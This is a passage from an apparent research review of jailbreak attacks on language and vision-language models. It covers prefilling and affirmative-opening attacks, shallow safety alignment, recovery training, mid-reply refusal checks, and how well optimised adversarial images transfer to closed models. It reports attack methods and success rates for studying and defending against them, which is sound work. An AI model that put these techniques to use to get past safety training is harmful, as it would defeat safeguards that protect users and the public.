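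This doesn't necessarily contradict the FigStep results, because most of the image prompts didn't hide anything. In 211 of the 363, the harmful words were in the typed message and the picture was harmless. Only 89 put text in the image, and 63 used a harmful picture with harmless text. The study is therefore better evidence that attaching a picture rarely helps an attack than that text in images has stopped working.

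*Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* suggests that attacks without gradients still work on newer open models. Its scattered-question attack succeeded on 48.1%, 52.7% and 57.6% of 750 harmful requests with the 4-, 8- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, as scored by a judge model. An earlier attack, which distracts the model with photographs instead of unrelated questions, reached 34.4%, 38.5% and 56.3%, so the newer attack had almost no advantage on the largest version. Both worked better on larger models, which fits Wei and colleagues' argument that greater ability can bring new weaknesses, though three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. OpenAI's moderation tool, used as a filter, caught almost none of the inputs.

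Wang and colleagues report the highest success rates, more than 95% on commercial models including GPT-4o and Gemini. Their attack, PolyJailbreak, combines text and image alterations from a library and uses reinforcement learning to adapt the combination to each target model. They define success broadly, so a reply that reveals a key principle or an intermediate step can count even if the model also explicitly refuses.

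## Why an affirmative opening can lead to a harmful answer

Many gradient-based attacks target only the first few words of a reply. Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that this works because once a language model had begun its reply with harmful text, it kept producing harmful text without further control by the attacker.

Targeting a short affirmative opening saves a lot of computation. Ideally, an attacker would optimise the input until the finished reply was harmful, but harmful replies come in countless versions, and testing for one means generating the whole reply and running backpropagation through every step. If the attacker fixes a short target in advance, a single forward pass gives its probability. A more basic problem is that someone looking for forbidden instructions doesn't have them to use as the target text. Words of agreement can serve as the target instead, because they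 are easy to guess and almost the same for every request.

Carlini and colleagues used toxic phrases as their target outputs. GCG and several later image attacks instead use a harmless affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", so they succeed only if the model then writes something harmful.

### An invented example

Let $A$ be the event that a reply opens with agreement. The probability of a harmful reply to request $x$ is then

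$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = P(A \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, A) + P(\text{not } A \mid x)\,P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{not } A)$$

Suppose that 60% of replies that open with agreement turn out harmful, compared with 0.1% of those that open with a refusal. A model that opens with agreement 1% of the time and otherwise refuses gives a harmful reply about 0.7% of the time ($0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.001$). If an attack raises the chance of agreement to 90% without changing what the model does after either kind of opening, the rate of harmful replies rises to 54%.

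Even when only 0.7% of replies are harmful, someone who sends the same request 100 times has about a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, if the tries are independent.

A developer could also try to lower the share of affirmative openings that lead to harmful replies, which is 60% here. If it were 3%, an attacker who got an affirmative opening 90% of the time would get a harmful reply only 2.7% of the time.

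An attack may change both the probability of an affirmative opening and the probability that a harmful answer follows it. An optimised image stays in the model's input for the whole reply, so it can also affect what comes after the opening. Prefilling guarantees the opening, even for requests the model would normally refuse, but the model may be more likely to back out of those later in the reply.

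### Safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens

Why should so much depend on the opening? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 study of optimised images.)

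Refusals usually begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such phrases alone by adding them to the start of replies from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. Without an added refusal, the base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. When its replies began with a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same phrase reduced harmful replies from 85.4% to 1.0%.

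A base model is trained on many texts in which people decline to do something, and they rarely go on to do it in the same text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to start its answer with a few words of refusal.

To see whether real training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base version, one token at a time. They wrote out a harmful answer $h$ to each instruction, using a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$, they gave both models the instruction and the answer up to that point, then measured how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities were:

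$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

This is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the base model gives "Sure" a 60% probability and the safety-trained model gives it 1%, the divergence is about 0.86. If they give a later token 55% and 50% respectively, it is about 0.005.

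For both the Llama and the Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Some of this difference may have little to do with safety, because any model has fewer options in the middle of a sentence than at the start of a reply. But the pattern is what one would expect from shallow alignment. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

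Prefilling tests this directly. The researchers fixed the first tokens of the harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The second row shows the same model after some extra training described below. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Harmful tokens prefilled | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

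Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies to these instructions. Prefilling five tokens produced most of the effect, and increasing the number from 20 to 40 made little difference. The tokens came from real harmful answers, so the experiment shows the effect of a harmful opening, not of agreement alone.

Shallow alignment also explains why some attacks work without a specially crafted prompt. Varying only the temperature and similar settings produced harmful replies to 54.9% of the instructions, presumably because some samples lacked the usual refusal phrase.

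It may also explain why a little retraining removes refusals so quickly. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. When the researchers repeated the attack with a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's, the rate after full fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

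### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it scores replies that the model itself has written, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful start to recover from.

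Their remedy was to supply the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to lower

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

This is the loss on the refusal when the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer have already appeared. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example; otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting texts read oddly because they switch to a refusal mid-sentence. The researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful.

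Recovery training reduced the success rate of prefilling to between 2.8% and 4.5%, as the table shows. It also made the model diverge more from the base model at later tokens. The model seems to have lost little usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training helped less against GCG, whose success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. GCG optimises a suffix to make the model start its answer by agreeing, so a model that can recover from that opening should resist the attack better. But the suffix, unlike a prefilled opening, is part of the input and may also make recovery less likely.

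### An explanation from autoregressive consistency

Ordinary safety training includes the later words of each refusal, so it's not obvious why the model learns little from them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributed shallow alignment to gradients that are largest at early tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later offered an explanation based on how training works.

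Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue whatever course its reply has already taken. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a strict assumption. For any reply $y$ in the safety training data, harmful or not, and any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of every next token:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

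Now consider how training changes a token's logit. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$ and logit $z$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial (-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

Training therefore raises the logit in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.9 for a first word of refusal to which the base model assigns 10% probability, but only 0.01 for a later word to which it assigns 99%. Once the reply has begun "I cannot", the base model can already finish the refusal, so training on the later words changes it very little.

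Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumption, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at late positions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. They also show that if training takes small enough steps, the probabilities at these positions stay near their starting values, so later steps have little effect on them either. The proof covers instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

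The assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. The measurements used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5. At that level, the gradient on the token's logit has magnitude 0.5, which is far from zero. The bound $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ becomes $C$, which would hold even without any consistency.

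Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call the result a soft version of their assumption. They note that 0.5 is a high probability for one exact word when several others have the same meaning. This is a reasonable defence of the general idea, but the proof concerns exact tokens, so it doesn't apply to a model whose probabilities stay near 0.5. The average may also combine some tokens that are almost certain with others that are highly uncertain, in which case the gradient would vanish only at some of them.

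The missing-examples explanation doesn't depend on the base model being nearly certain of anything. Recovery training provides direct evidence for this explanation, because adding the examples changed the behaviour. Larger gradients at early tokens may still contribute.

### Harmful text after a refusal

If models tend to continue the current course of a reply, a harmful passage should lead to more harmful text wherever it appears, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting a reply begin as a refusal, cutting it off at a random point, adding a short piece of a harmful answer and asking the model to continue. The attack succeeded in more than 75% of cases on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B.

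This has little practical use as an attack, because anyone able to insert text into a reply could leave out the refusal and prefill the harmful text directly. It is more useful for testing the mechanism, since the model had already produced a normal refusal opening and still went on to comply.

The researchers then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training. One used ordinary refusals. Another was recovery training, with refusals that follow the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. In the last, a harmful passage interrupted a refusal at one of 32 random positions, and the model practised on whichever position made it most likely to continue harmfully. The success rates with harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens, in per cent, were:

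| Further training | Inserted, 25 | Inserted, 100 | Prefilled, 25 | Prefilled, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Recovery from insertions | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Training on more ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both prefilling and insertion attacks. Recovery training worked well against prefilling but less well against insertions, while training on insertions cut the success rate of 25-token insertions to 2.7%. Each of these two methods worked best against the attack it resembled, and about a fifth of 100-token prefills still succeeded against each.

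Results on two other models were similar, except that on Gemma-2-9B, training on insertions was clearly worse than recovery training against 25-token prefills, at 13.8% compared with 7.1%. This makes it hard to call training on insertions a general improvement.

### What happens inside the model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found evidence that a prefilled opening does not make a model comply by hiding the harmful nature of the request. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeing opening reduced refusals from 100% to 3%. Kwon trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations at the last token of the request. The harmful requests that the model answered after the opening still had an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones.

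Part of this result is unavoidable, because the causal mask prevents a prefilled opening from changing the activations computed for the request before it. The experiment also shows that these activations clearly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model goes on to comply.

Kwon also tested whether the opening acts specifically on safety training. In a base Qwen model, he blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefilled words. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other words left it at 64%. The base model had no safety training to disable, so the opening must steer the reply more generally. This is good support for autoregressive consistency as a description of behaviour, whether or not the proof holds.

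Most of the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters. The prefill was somewhat less effective on two larger models, where refusals fell from 98% to 24% and from 100% to 15%.

### Checking a reply partway through

If a model's activations still indicate harm after it has begun a harmful reply, a developer could use them to stop the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to do this without retraining the model.

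During safety training, refusals come right after the special markers that open each of the model's turns. One defense inserts these markers again in the middle of a reply, for example every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the reply. A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the inserted markers instead of generating a branch.

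Zhang and colleagues tested this with much longer prefills than earlier studies. The text came from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to be harmful, whose answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. With 500 harmful tokens prefilled, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61%. Inserting the markers raised the original model's refusal rate to between 79% and 94%, and the classifier stopped at least 99.7%. On ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming, the classifier wrongly stopped at most 1.8% of replies.

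Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. With the markers inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. This suggests that the model could still refuse. It did so when the text around it looked like the beginning of a turn, where its training would have placed refusals.

For models without the added checks, the researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. A reply without such a phrase may still be useless to an attacker, so these figures may overstate the harm. The defence lets some harmful text through before the first check. Like DiffPure, it protects only systems that the developer or another operator controls.

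### Agreement is often not enough

Newer models don't always comply with a harmful request after an affirmative opening. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on open-weight models, using 179 plainly harmful requests. They wrote five versions of each opening and counted an attack as successful if any version produced a reply that two judge models both rated as seriously helpful.

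Across six recent large models, generic agreeing openings succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Agreeing openings that also named the subject of the request reached 47.1%, and the best of the more elaborate openings reached 73.7%. A generic offer of help can lead naturally to a safe alternative or a warning, whereas an opening about the forbidden subject leaves less room for either.

An attacker who can try all 115 openings does much better. When the researchers counted a request as answered if any opening worked, success approached 100% for nearly all the models. Some of this comes from the number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of requests when each was asked 115 times with no prefill. Bigger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

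A model that reasons before answering produces output with two beginnings, one for the reasoning and one for the visible answer. Struppek and colleagues usually prefilled the reasoning. Several models then wrote harmful material in their reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, which makes sense for an open model because the person running it can read the reasoning.

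OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was more resistant. When the researchers placed the openings in its reasoning, all of them together succeeded on only 25% of requests. Success rose to at least 99% when they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, so reasoning protected the model only when the attacker didn't skip it. Even then the protection was limited, because an opening tailored to the way gpt-oss normally reasons succeeded 92.2% of the time.

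*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) tested planted reasoning with and without a prefilled opening in the visible answer, running 1,800 tests on three models. Planted reasoning alone succeeded about 0% of the time. Adding a simple prefilled opening raised the success rate to as high as 99%, though Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly immune. These results are consistent with the refusals that Struppek and colleagues saw after harmful reasoning. In both cases, models that could write the start of their own answer often refused at that point.

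Some training methods also move the decision away from the first words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to respond. The versions with and without safety training diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the divergence then faded. Shallow alignment therefore results from how developers train models rather than being inherent to language models. But the fading suggests that after the decision, this model too mostly continues the response it has begun.

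### Who can still prefill

Whether customers can prefill a closed model depends on the provider. In its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic used to recommend that customers prefill replies to control their format or keep a character consistent.

Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling, including through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from the software company Agno. A user's forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces a June 2026 error message that the conversation must end with a user message. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models in the experiments above, are older. Anthropic's change applies only to its own models, and Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers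 supported prefilling.

Where a provider has removed it, an attacker has to influence the opening through the text or images in the input.

### Images that never aimed for agreement

The prefilling experiments used text requests, although some of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4, also accept images. Prefilling probably has a similar effect when images are attached, because vision-language models also write their replies one token at a time. But an image can raise or lower a model's refusal rate, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

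The 2023 image study shows that an attack can work without an affirmative target, since its targets were all abusive sentences. The image may still have worked partly by making an affirmative opening more likely as a side effect. The study measured whole replies, so its results don't show whether this happened. One test would be to start the replies with a refusal while the image is attached. If the model still complied, the image must also affect what comes after the opening.

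Targeting an affirmative response may matter more on newer models. UltraBreak, which does this, succeeded on Qwen2-VL-7B, where the 2023 method failed. But the two attacks differ in many other ways, including the text that UltraBreak adds.

An affirmative opening is also a poor measure of success. A model can open with "Sure" and then refuse, change the subject or write something useless, and in each case the loss on the opening is low. This may partly explain why loss was a poor guide in Hao and colleagues' tests.

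## Whether an optimised image works on models the attacker cannot open

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested an optimised image on the model they had used to make it. With a closed model, the attacker has to make the image on another model, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers, meaning it also works on the closed one.

How much gradient attacks threaten closed models depends largely on whether optimised images transfer to them, because the alternatives take many queries. Without transfer, an attacker has to estimate gradients, as ZO-SPSA does, or compare the model's replies.

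A high success rate on the closed model doesn't prove that an image has transferred. The model might have complied with an ordinary picture, or the text of the attack might have done the work. If $\hat{x}$ is the optimised image, $x_0$ an ordinary one, and $\text{ASR}_B$ the success rate on target model $B$ with the same text and the same number of tries, the relevant quantity is

$$\text{gain}_B = \text{ASR}_B(\hat{x}) - \text{ASR}_B(x_0)$$

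### Why researchers expected transfer

By 2016, researchers had reported that adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers. The usual explanation is that classifiers trained on similar pictures learn similar features, so a change that misleads one tends to mislead another. Text attacks gave another reason to expect transfer to closed models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open language models and found that they also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

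*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) cites both results, and the success of optimised images on open models, as grounds for expecting image jailbreaks to transfer. It also cites a 2024 paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, so the evidence from text was already in dispute.

The earlier toy example helps show what transfer requires. There, the attacker moved every pixel value by 16/255 in the direction of model $A$'s gradient, which raised the log-odds of agreeing by about 4.7. Suppose a second model, $B$, has gradients of the same average size, and that their signs match $A$'s for a fraction $q$ of the pixel values. If the size of a gradient has nothing to do with whether the signs match, then

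$$\Delta s_B \approx (2q - 1) \times 4.7$$

With $q = 0.5$, the value expected by chance, the matches and mismatches cancel and $B$ hardly changes. With $q = 0.6$, $B$'s probability of agreeing rises from 5% to 11%, and with $q = 0.8$ it rises to about 46%. Transfer therefore depends on how similarly the two models respond to the same pixels.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues tested image attacks on more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 that they built and released. Most of the 40 came from the Prismatic suite, whose models differ in their vision encoders, language models and training data. These differences let the researchers check which similarities between two models affect whether an image optimised on one works on the other.

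They looked for universal images. For a set of attacked models $m$ and a list of harmful requests $t_n$ with harmful answers $y_n$, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_m \sum_n -\log p_m(y_n \mid t_n, x)$$

They used three collections of requests and answers, including one in which every answer began with "Sure". The main judge, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful each reply was and how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions.

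The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was made for in fewer than 500 gradient steps, and safety training in the language model didn't slow the attack. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Starting the optimisation from a different picture or using a different collection of requests made no difference.

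The study also optimised images against three groups of eight models, because using several surrogates had improved transfer in earlier work on classifiers and text. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on requests it hadn't been optimised for, but on no models outside the group. Much longer optimisation didn't improve transfer.

### How similar the models have to be

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between models that were almost copies of one another. Their four models started with the same encoder, the same language model and the same random values in the connector, the small network between the two. All four trained on the same image conversations, and three also had extra data. An image optimised on one model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimised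 on.

Continued training also weakened the effect. The researchers optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later versions of the same model. It worked best on the versions trained for another quarter or half pass. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not much above the roughly 30% without an attack.

Some developers train a vision-language model's connector and language model together from the start, while others train the connector alone first. Schaeffer and colleagues compared two otherwise identical models that differed in this way, and found that an image optimised on the one trained jointly from the start failed on the other. Training the connector alone first simply changes its starting point for the joint training. They concluded that the way visual features enter the language model matters a great deal for transfer.

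This also helps explain why a shared encoder wasn't enough for the image to transfer. If the encoder stays fixed during training, two models that share it compute the same features from an image. The difference that made the image jailbreak one model and not the other must therefore arise later, in the connector or the language model.

Images did transfer when they were optimised on more models closely resembling the target. From nine very similar models, the researchers picked one as the target and optimised an image on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase, and with all eight the harmfulness score came close to the maximum. The exception was again the model whose connector had been trained alone first, which resisted even the image made on all eight.

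An outsider attacking a commercial model rarely has eight near-copies of it. The result would matter more for a company that sells a lightly retrained version of a public model, because an attacker could retrain the same public model in several ways and use those versions as surrogates.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested only open models, and limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. They stress that they are not claiming transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

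### Why eight surrogates were no harder than one

Jailbreaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as jailbreaking one model, and the loss ended up equally low. This is surprising if the attack has to exploit a weakness that all eight share.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. There are roughly $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used, 512 by 512 pixels, compared with about $10^{104}$ possible suffixes of the length Zou and colleagues used. With that many options, the optimiser could find an image that works on each surrogate for a different reason and fails on a new model, much as a flexible enough curve can pass through eight points and miss the ninth.

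The toy example gives the same result. Suppose eight models have gradients of equal size with unrelated signs, and each pixel value moves in the direction that matches the sign of most of the gradients, or stays the same if there is a tie. On average, each model gets about 27% of the increase that an attack on it alone would produce. With a limit of 64/255, the linear approximation gives an increase of about 5.2, enough to raise the probability of agreeing from 5% to about 90% on all eight models. The image would hardly affect a ninth, unrelated model. The approximation is poor for changes this large, but it shows how an image can work on a whole group of models that have no common weakness.

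If the eight models are close relatives, their gradients point in similar directions more often, and the direction most of them share is likely to work on the ninth as well. This fits the successful experiment with near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test their explanation directly, but it suggests that restricting the image should help more than adding unrelated surrogates. Several later attacks restrict the image. UltraBreak, for example, requires it to work after random cropping or resizing.

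### Why more toxicity is not yet a jailbreak

The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues conflicts less with these results than it first seems to, because its optimised image transferred only weakly. When they gave LLaVA an image optimised on MiniGPT-4, the share of toxic continuations rose from 9.2% to 17.9%. An image optimised on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%, so the transferred image achieved about a fifth of the direct attack's increase.

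This is evidence that some of the image's effect carried over from one model to the other. But the model only had to continue sentences, so it had no harmful request to refuse and nothing useful to reveal. A slightly ruder model would score higher even if it still refused every request for help with a crime. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same distinction, crediting the 2023 study with showing increased toxicity on other models but not a full jailbreak.

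The two studies also measure different amounts of change. An image can shift a model's word choice slightly without turning a refusal into an answer. In the toy example, raising the log-odds by 0.7 takes a probability of 9% to about 17%, but a probability of 1% to only 2%.

### Mosaic and the contribution of text

In April 2026, *Mosaic* reported much higher success rates on commercial models. Its surrogates were two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and a BLIP-2 model, all small and several years old. The targets were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on all 1,680 requests in MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as a success.

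The attack optimises a separate image for each request, with a limit of 32/255. It also changes the text by putting the words of the request in random order and asking for a reply that starts with an agreeing phrase. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased request with its usual image | 34.0 | 26.5 | 30.1 |
| *Mosaic* without image optimisation | 44.8 | 42.9 | 40.4 |
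| *Mosaic* without word shuffling | 54.9 | 55.3 | 51.9 |
| Full attack | 69.7 | 70.7 | 67.0 |

More than half of the headline figure remains when the attack does not change the image. Optimising the image adds 25 to 28 percentage points, which would still be a substantial transfer effect if the comparison were fair.

Some of the 25 to 28 point gain may come from extra tries rather than from optimising the image. The attack submits the current image to the target every 20 optimisation steps and stops as soon as the judge's score reaches 4. If that fails after 200 steps, it reshuffles the words and starts again, for up to ten rounds. That allows around 100 tries per request, compared with only ten for the version without image optimisation if it sent one prompt per round. The extra tries could matter more because the same judge's score determines both when the attack stops and what counts as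 a success. Randomly altered images, with the same number of tries, would make a better baseline.

The study's results do support Schaeffer and colleagues' view that similarity matters. On two open targets, images made on a model from the target's own family worked better than images made on an unrelated one. But unrelated surrogates could also help. Against GPT-4o, images made on one surrogate succeeded 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 63% to 65% for pairs and 69.7% for all three together. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no such benefit from groups of eight, but they were looking for one image that worked on every request, and they didn't use the target's replies as feedback, so the results aren't directly comparable.

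Blurring the image before sending it lowered the success rate on all three targets, more than JPEG compression did. This suggests that fine pixel patterns contribute to the attack's success, although blurring also makes any words in the image harder to read.

### Success on any one of four models

An attacker who gets a refusal from one chatbot can try another. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack on a group of models as successful if at least one of them gives a harmful reply.

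The paper reports success rates of up to 100% on open models, with a separate image generator trained against each one. These rates show what white-box attacks can do, but not whether the images transfer to other models.

The researchers paired each closed model with an open surrogate that they expected to share its weaknesses. They used Qwen2-VL for Qwen-VL-Max, GLM-4V-9B for GLM-4V-Plus, Gemma 3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and MiniGPT-4 for GPT-4o. An open model called Beaver-Dam-7B judged the replies to requests from AdvBench. The attack succeeded on 51.2% of requests to Qwen-VL-Max, 61.2% to GLM-4V-Plus, 46.1% to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 55.2% to GPT-4o. At least one of the four models complied with 86.8% of requests.

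The last figure sounds much more alarming than the other four, but most of the increase comes from counting any success. If the four models failed independently of one another, the combined rate would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.512)(1 - 0.612)(1 - 0.461)(1 - 0.552) \approx 95\%$$

The actual rate was lower, so some requests tended to fail on all four. The combined rate reasonably measures what a persistent person could get, but the average of about 53% better measures transfer to a single model.

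Even that average doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation. The closed-model test compares two versions of the attack, without plain-text requests or ordinary pictures as baselines. The underlying method starts from images related to the request, and such images can raise compliance without any optimisation. The results also don't separate the image's effect from the accompanying text's. All four targets date from 2024 or earlier.

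Xiang and colleagues report that random pairings of surrogates and targets worked less well than the chosen ones. This again suggests that attacks transfer better between related models, though a public model resembles its company's commercial model far less than the near-copies in the 2024 study resembled each other.

### Newer models and an unexplained pattern

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (October 2026) claims that optimised images transfer to more recent systems. The researchers optimised images on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and tested them on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 13 categories of harmful request. With GPT-6 as the judge, the images succeeded on average 41.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 47.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, which uses readable text instead of gradients, reached 17.3% and 19.7%.

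The attack makes an image for a particular request, and the text is the harmful question itself, so persuasive wording isn't an obvious explanation for its success. But the paper gives no text-only success rate for the two commercial models. The researchers also trained two small classifiers on each target model's earlier replies and used them to guide the optimisation. The first predicted whether an image would get an answer, and the second predicted whether the answer would be harmful. In a test on open models, removing the first classifier cut the success rate on InternVL3.5-8B from 70.0% to 39.3%, so part of the reported transfer depends on queries to the target.

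The open-model results are hard to reconcile with those of Schaeffer and colleagues. Images made on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 74.6% of the time on that model and 78.6% of the time on the unrelated Gemma-3-12B. A universal image also worked on 34 of 40 new requests to Qwen3-VL-8B and on 22 of 40 to InternVL3.5-8B.

There is, however, a problem with the published numbers. On GPT-5.6, the attack's success rate in 12 of the 13 categories fits a single formula to within 0.02 percentage points:

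$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attack}} = 12.92 + 1.692 \times \text{ASR}_{\text{FigStep}}$$

The reported variation between runs is 3 to 6 percentage points, so separate measurements shouldn't line up nearly this closely. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of the 13 categories fit a different line just as well. For plain-text requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a reply's wording is) also rises in a straight line with the success rate across all 13 categories, to within 0.01.

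The paper's discussion of the results doesn't mention these patterns, and the figures alone can't show what caused them. Until the researchers explain them or another team repeats the experiment, the results are poor evidence that optimised images transfer to current commercial models.

### Images that make a model misdescribe what it sees

Some research that reports successful attacks on closed models has a different aim. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly alter one photograph so that a model describes another. In their examples, a commercial model asked to describe the altered photograph gives a description related to the second picture, though a person would still see the first.

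The method resembles the encoder-only attack by Shayegani and colleagues, but it uses several public encoders at once and doesn't assume that the target contains any of them. With $f_m$ for the encoders, $x_s$ for the photograph and $x_{\text{tar}}$ for the picture to imitate, it looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_m D_m\big( f_m(x_s + \delta), \; f_m(x_{\text{tar}}) \big)$$

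Here $D_m$ measures how far apart the two images' features are, both for each image as a whole and for groups of similar patches. The formula includes neither the language model nor any harmful reply. Jia and colleagues report that their attack outperforms earlier ones of the same kind on open and closed models, though they say those earlier attacks had limited success against advanced closed systems.

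Success rates for attacks that make a model misdescribe an image can't be read as jailbreak rates, even when both kinds of study test the same commercial models. A model that calls a photograph of a dog a photograph of a car has answered a request for a description incorrectly, but its safety training has not failed.

Attacks that make a model misperceive an image probably transfer more easily than attacks that bypass its refusals. Developers train vision encoders to represent what is in a picture, and encoders from different companies must distinguish many of the same objects. An image altered so that several public encoders represent it as closer to "car" may therefore have the same effect on a private one. A refusal depends on how a particular language model responds to particular visual tokens, which is much less likely to be similar across companies.

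Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues support this. Their jailbreak images failed even on other models with the same encoder. An image that exactly imitated another picture's features would work on all of those models, because they would receive the same features for both.

A misdescription also requires a smaller change in the model's output than a jailbreak does. A few wrong words in an otherwise ordinary answer can be enough, whereas a jailbreak has to get past the refusal and then keep the model giving harmful and useful information for the rest of the reply.

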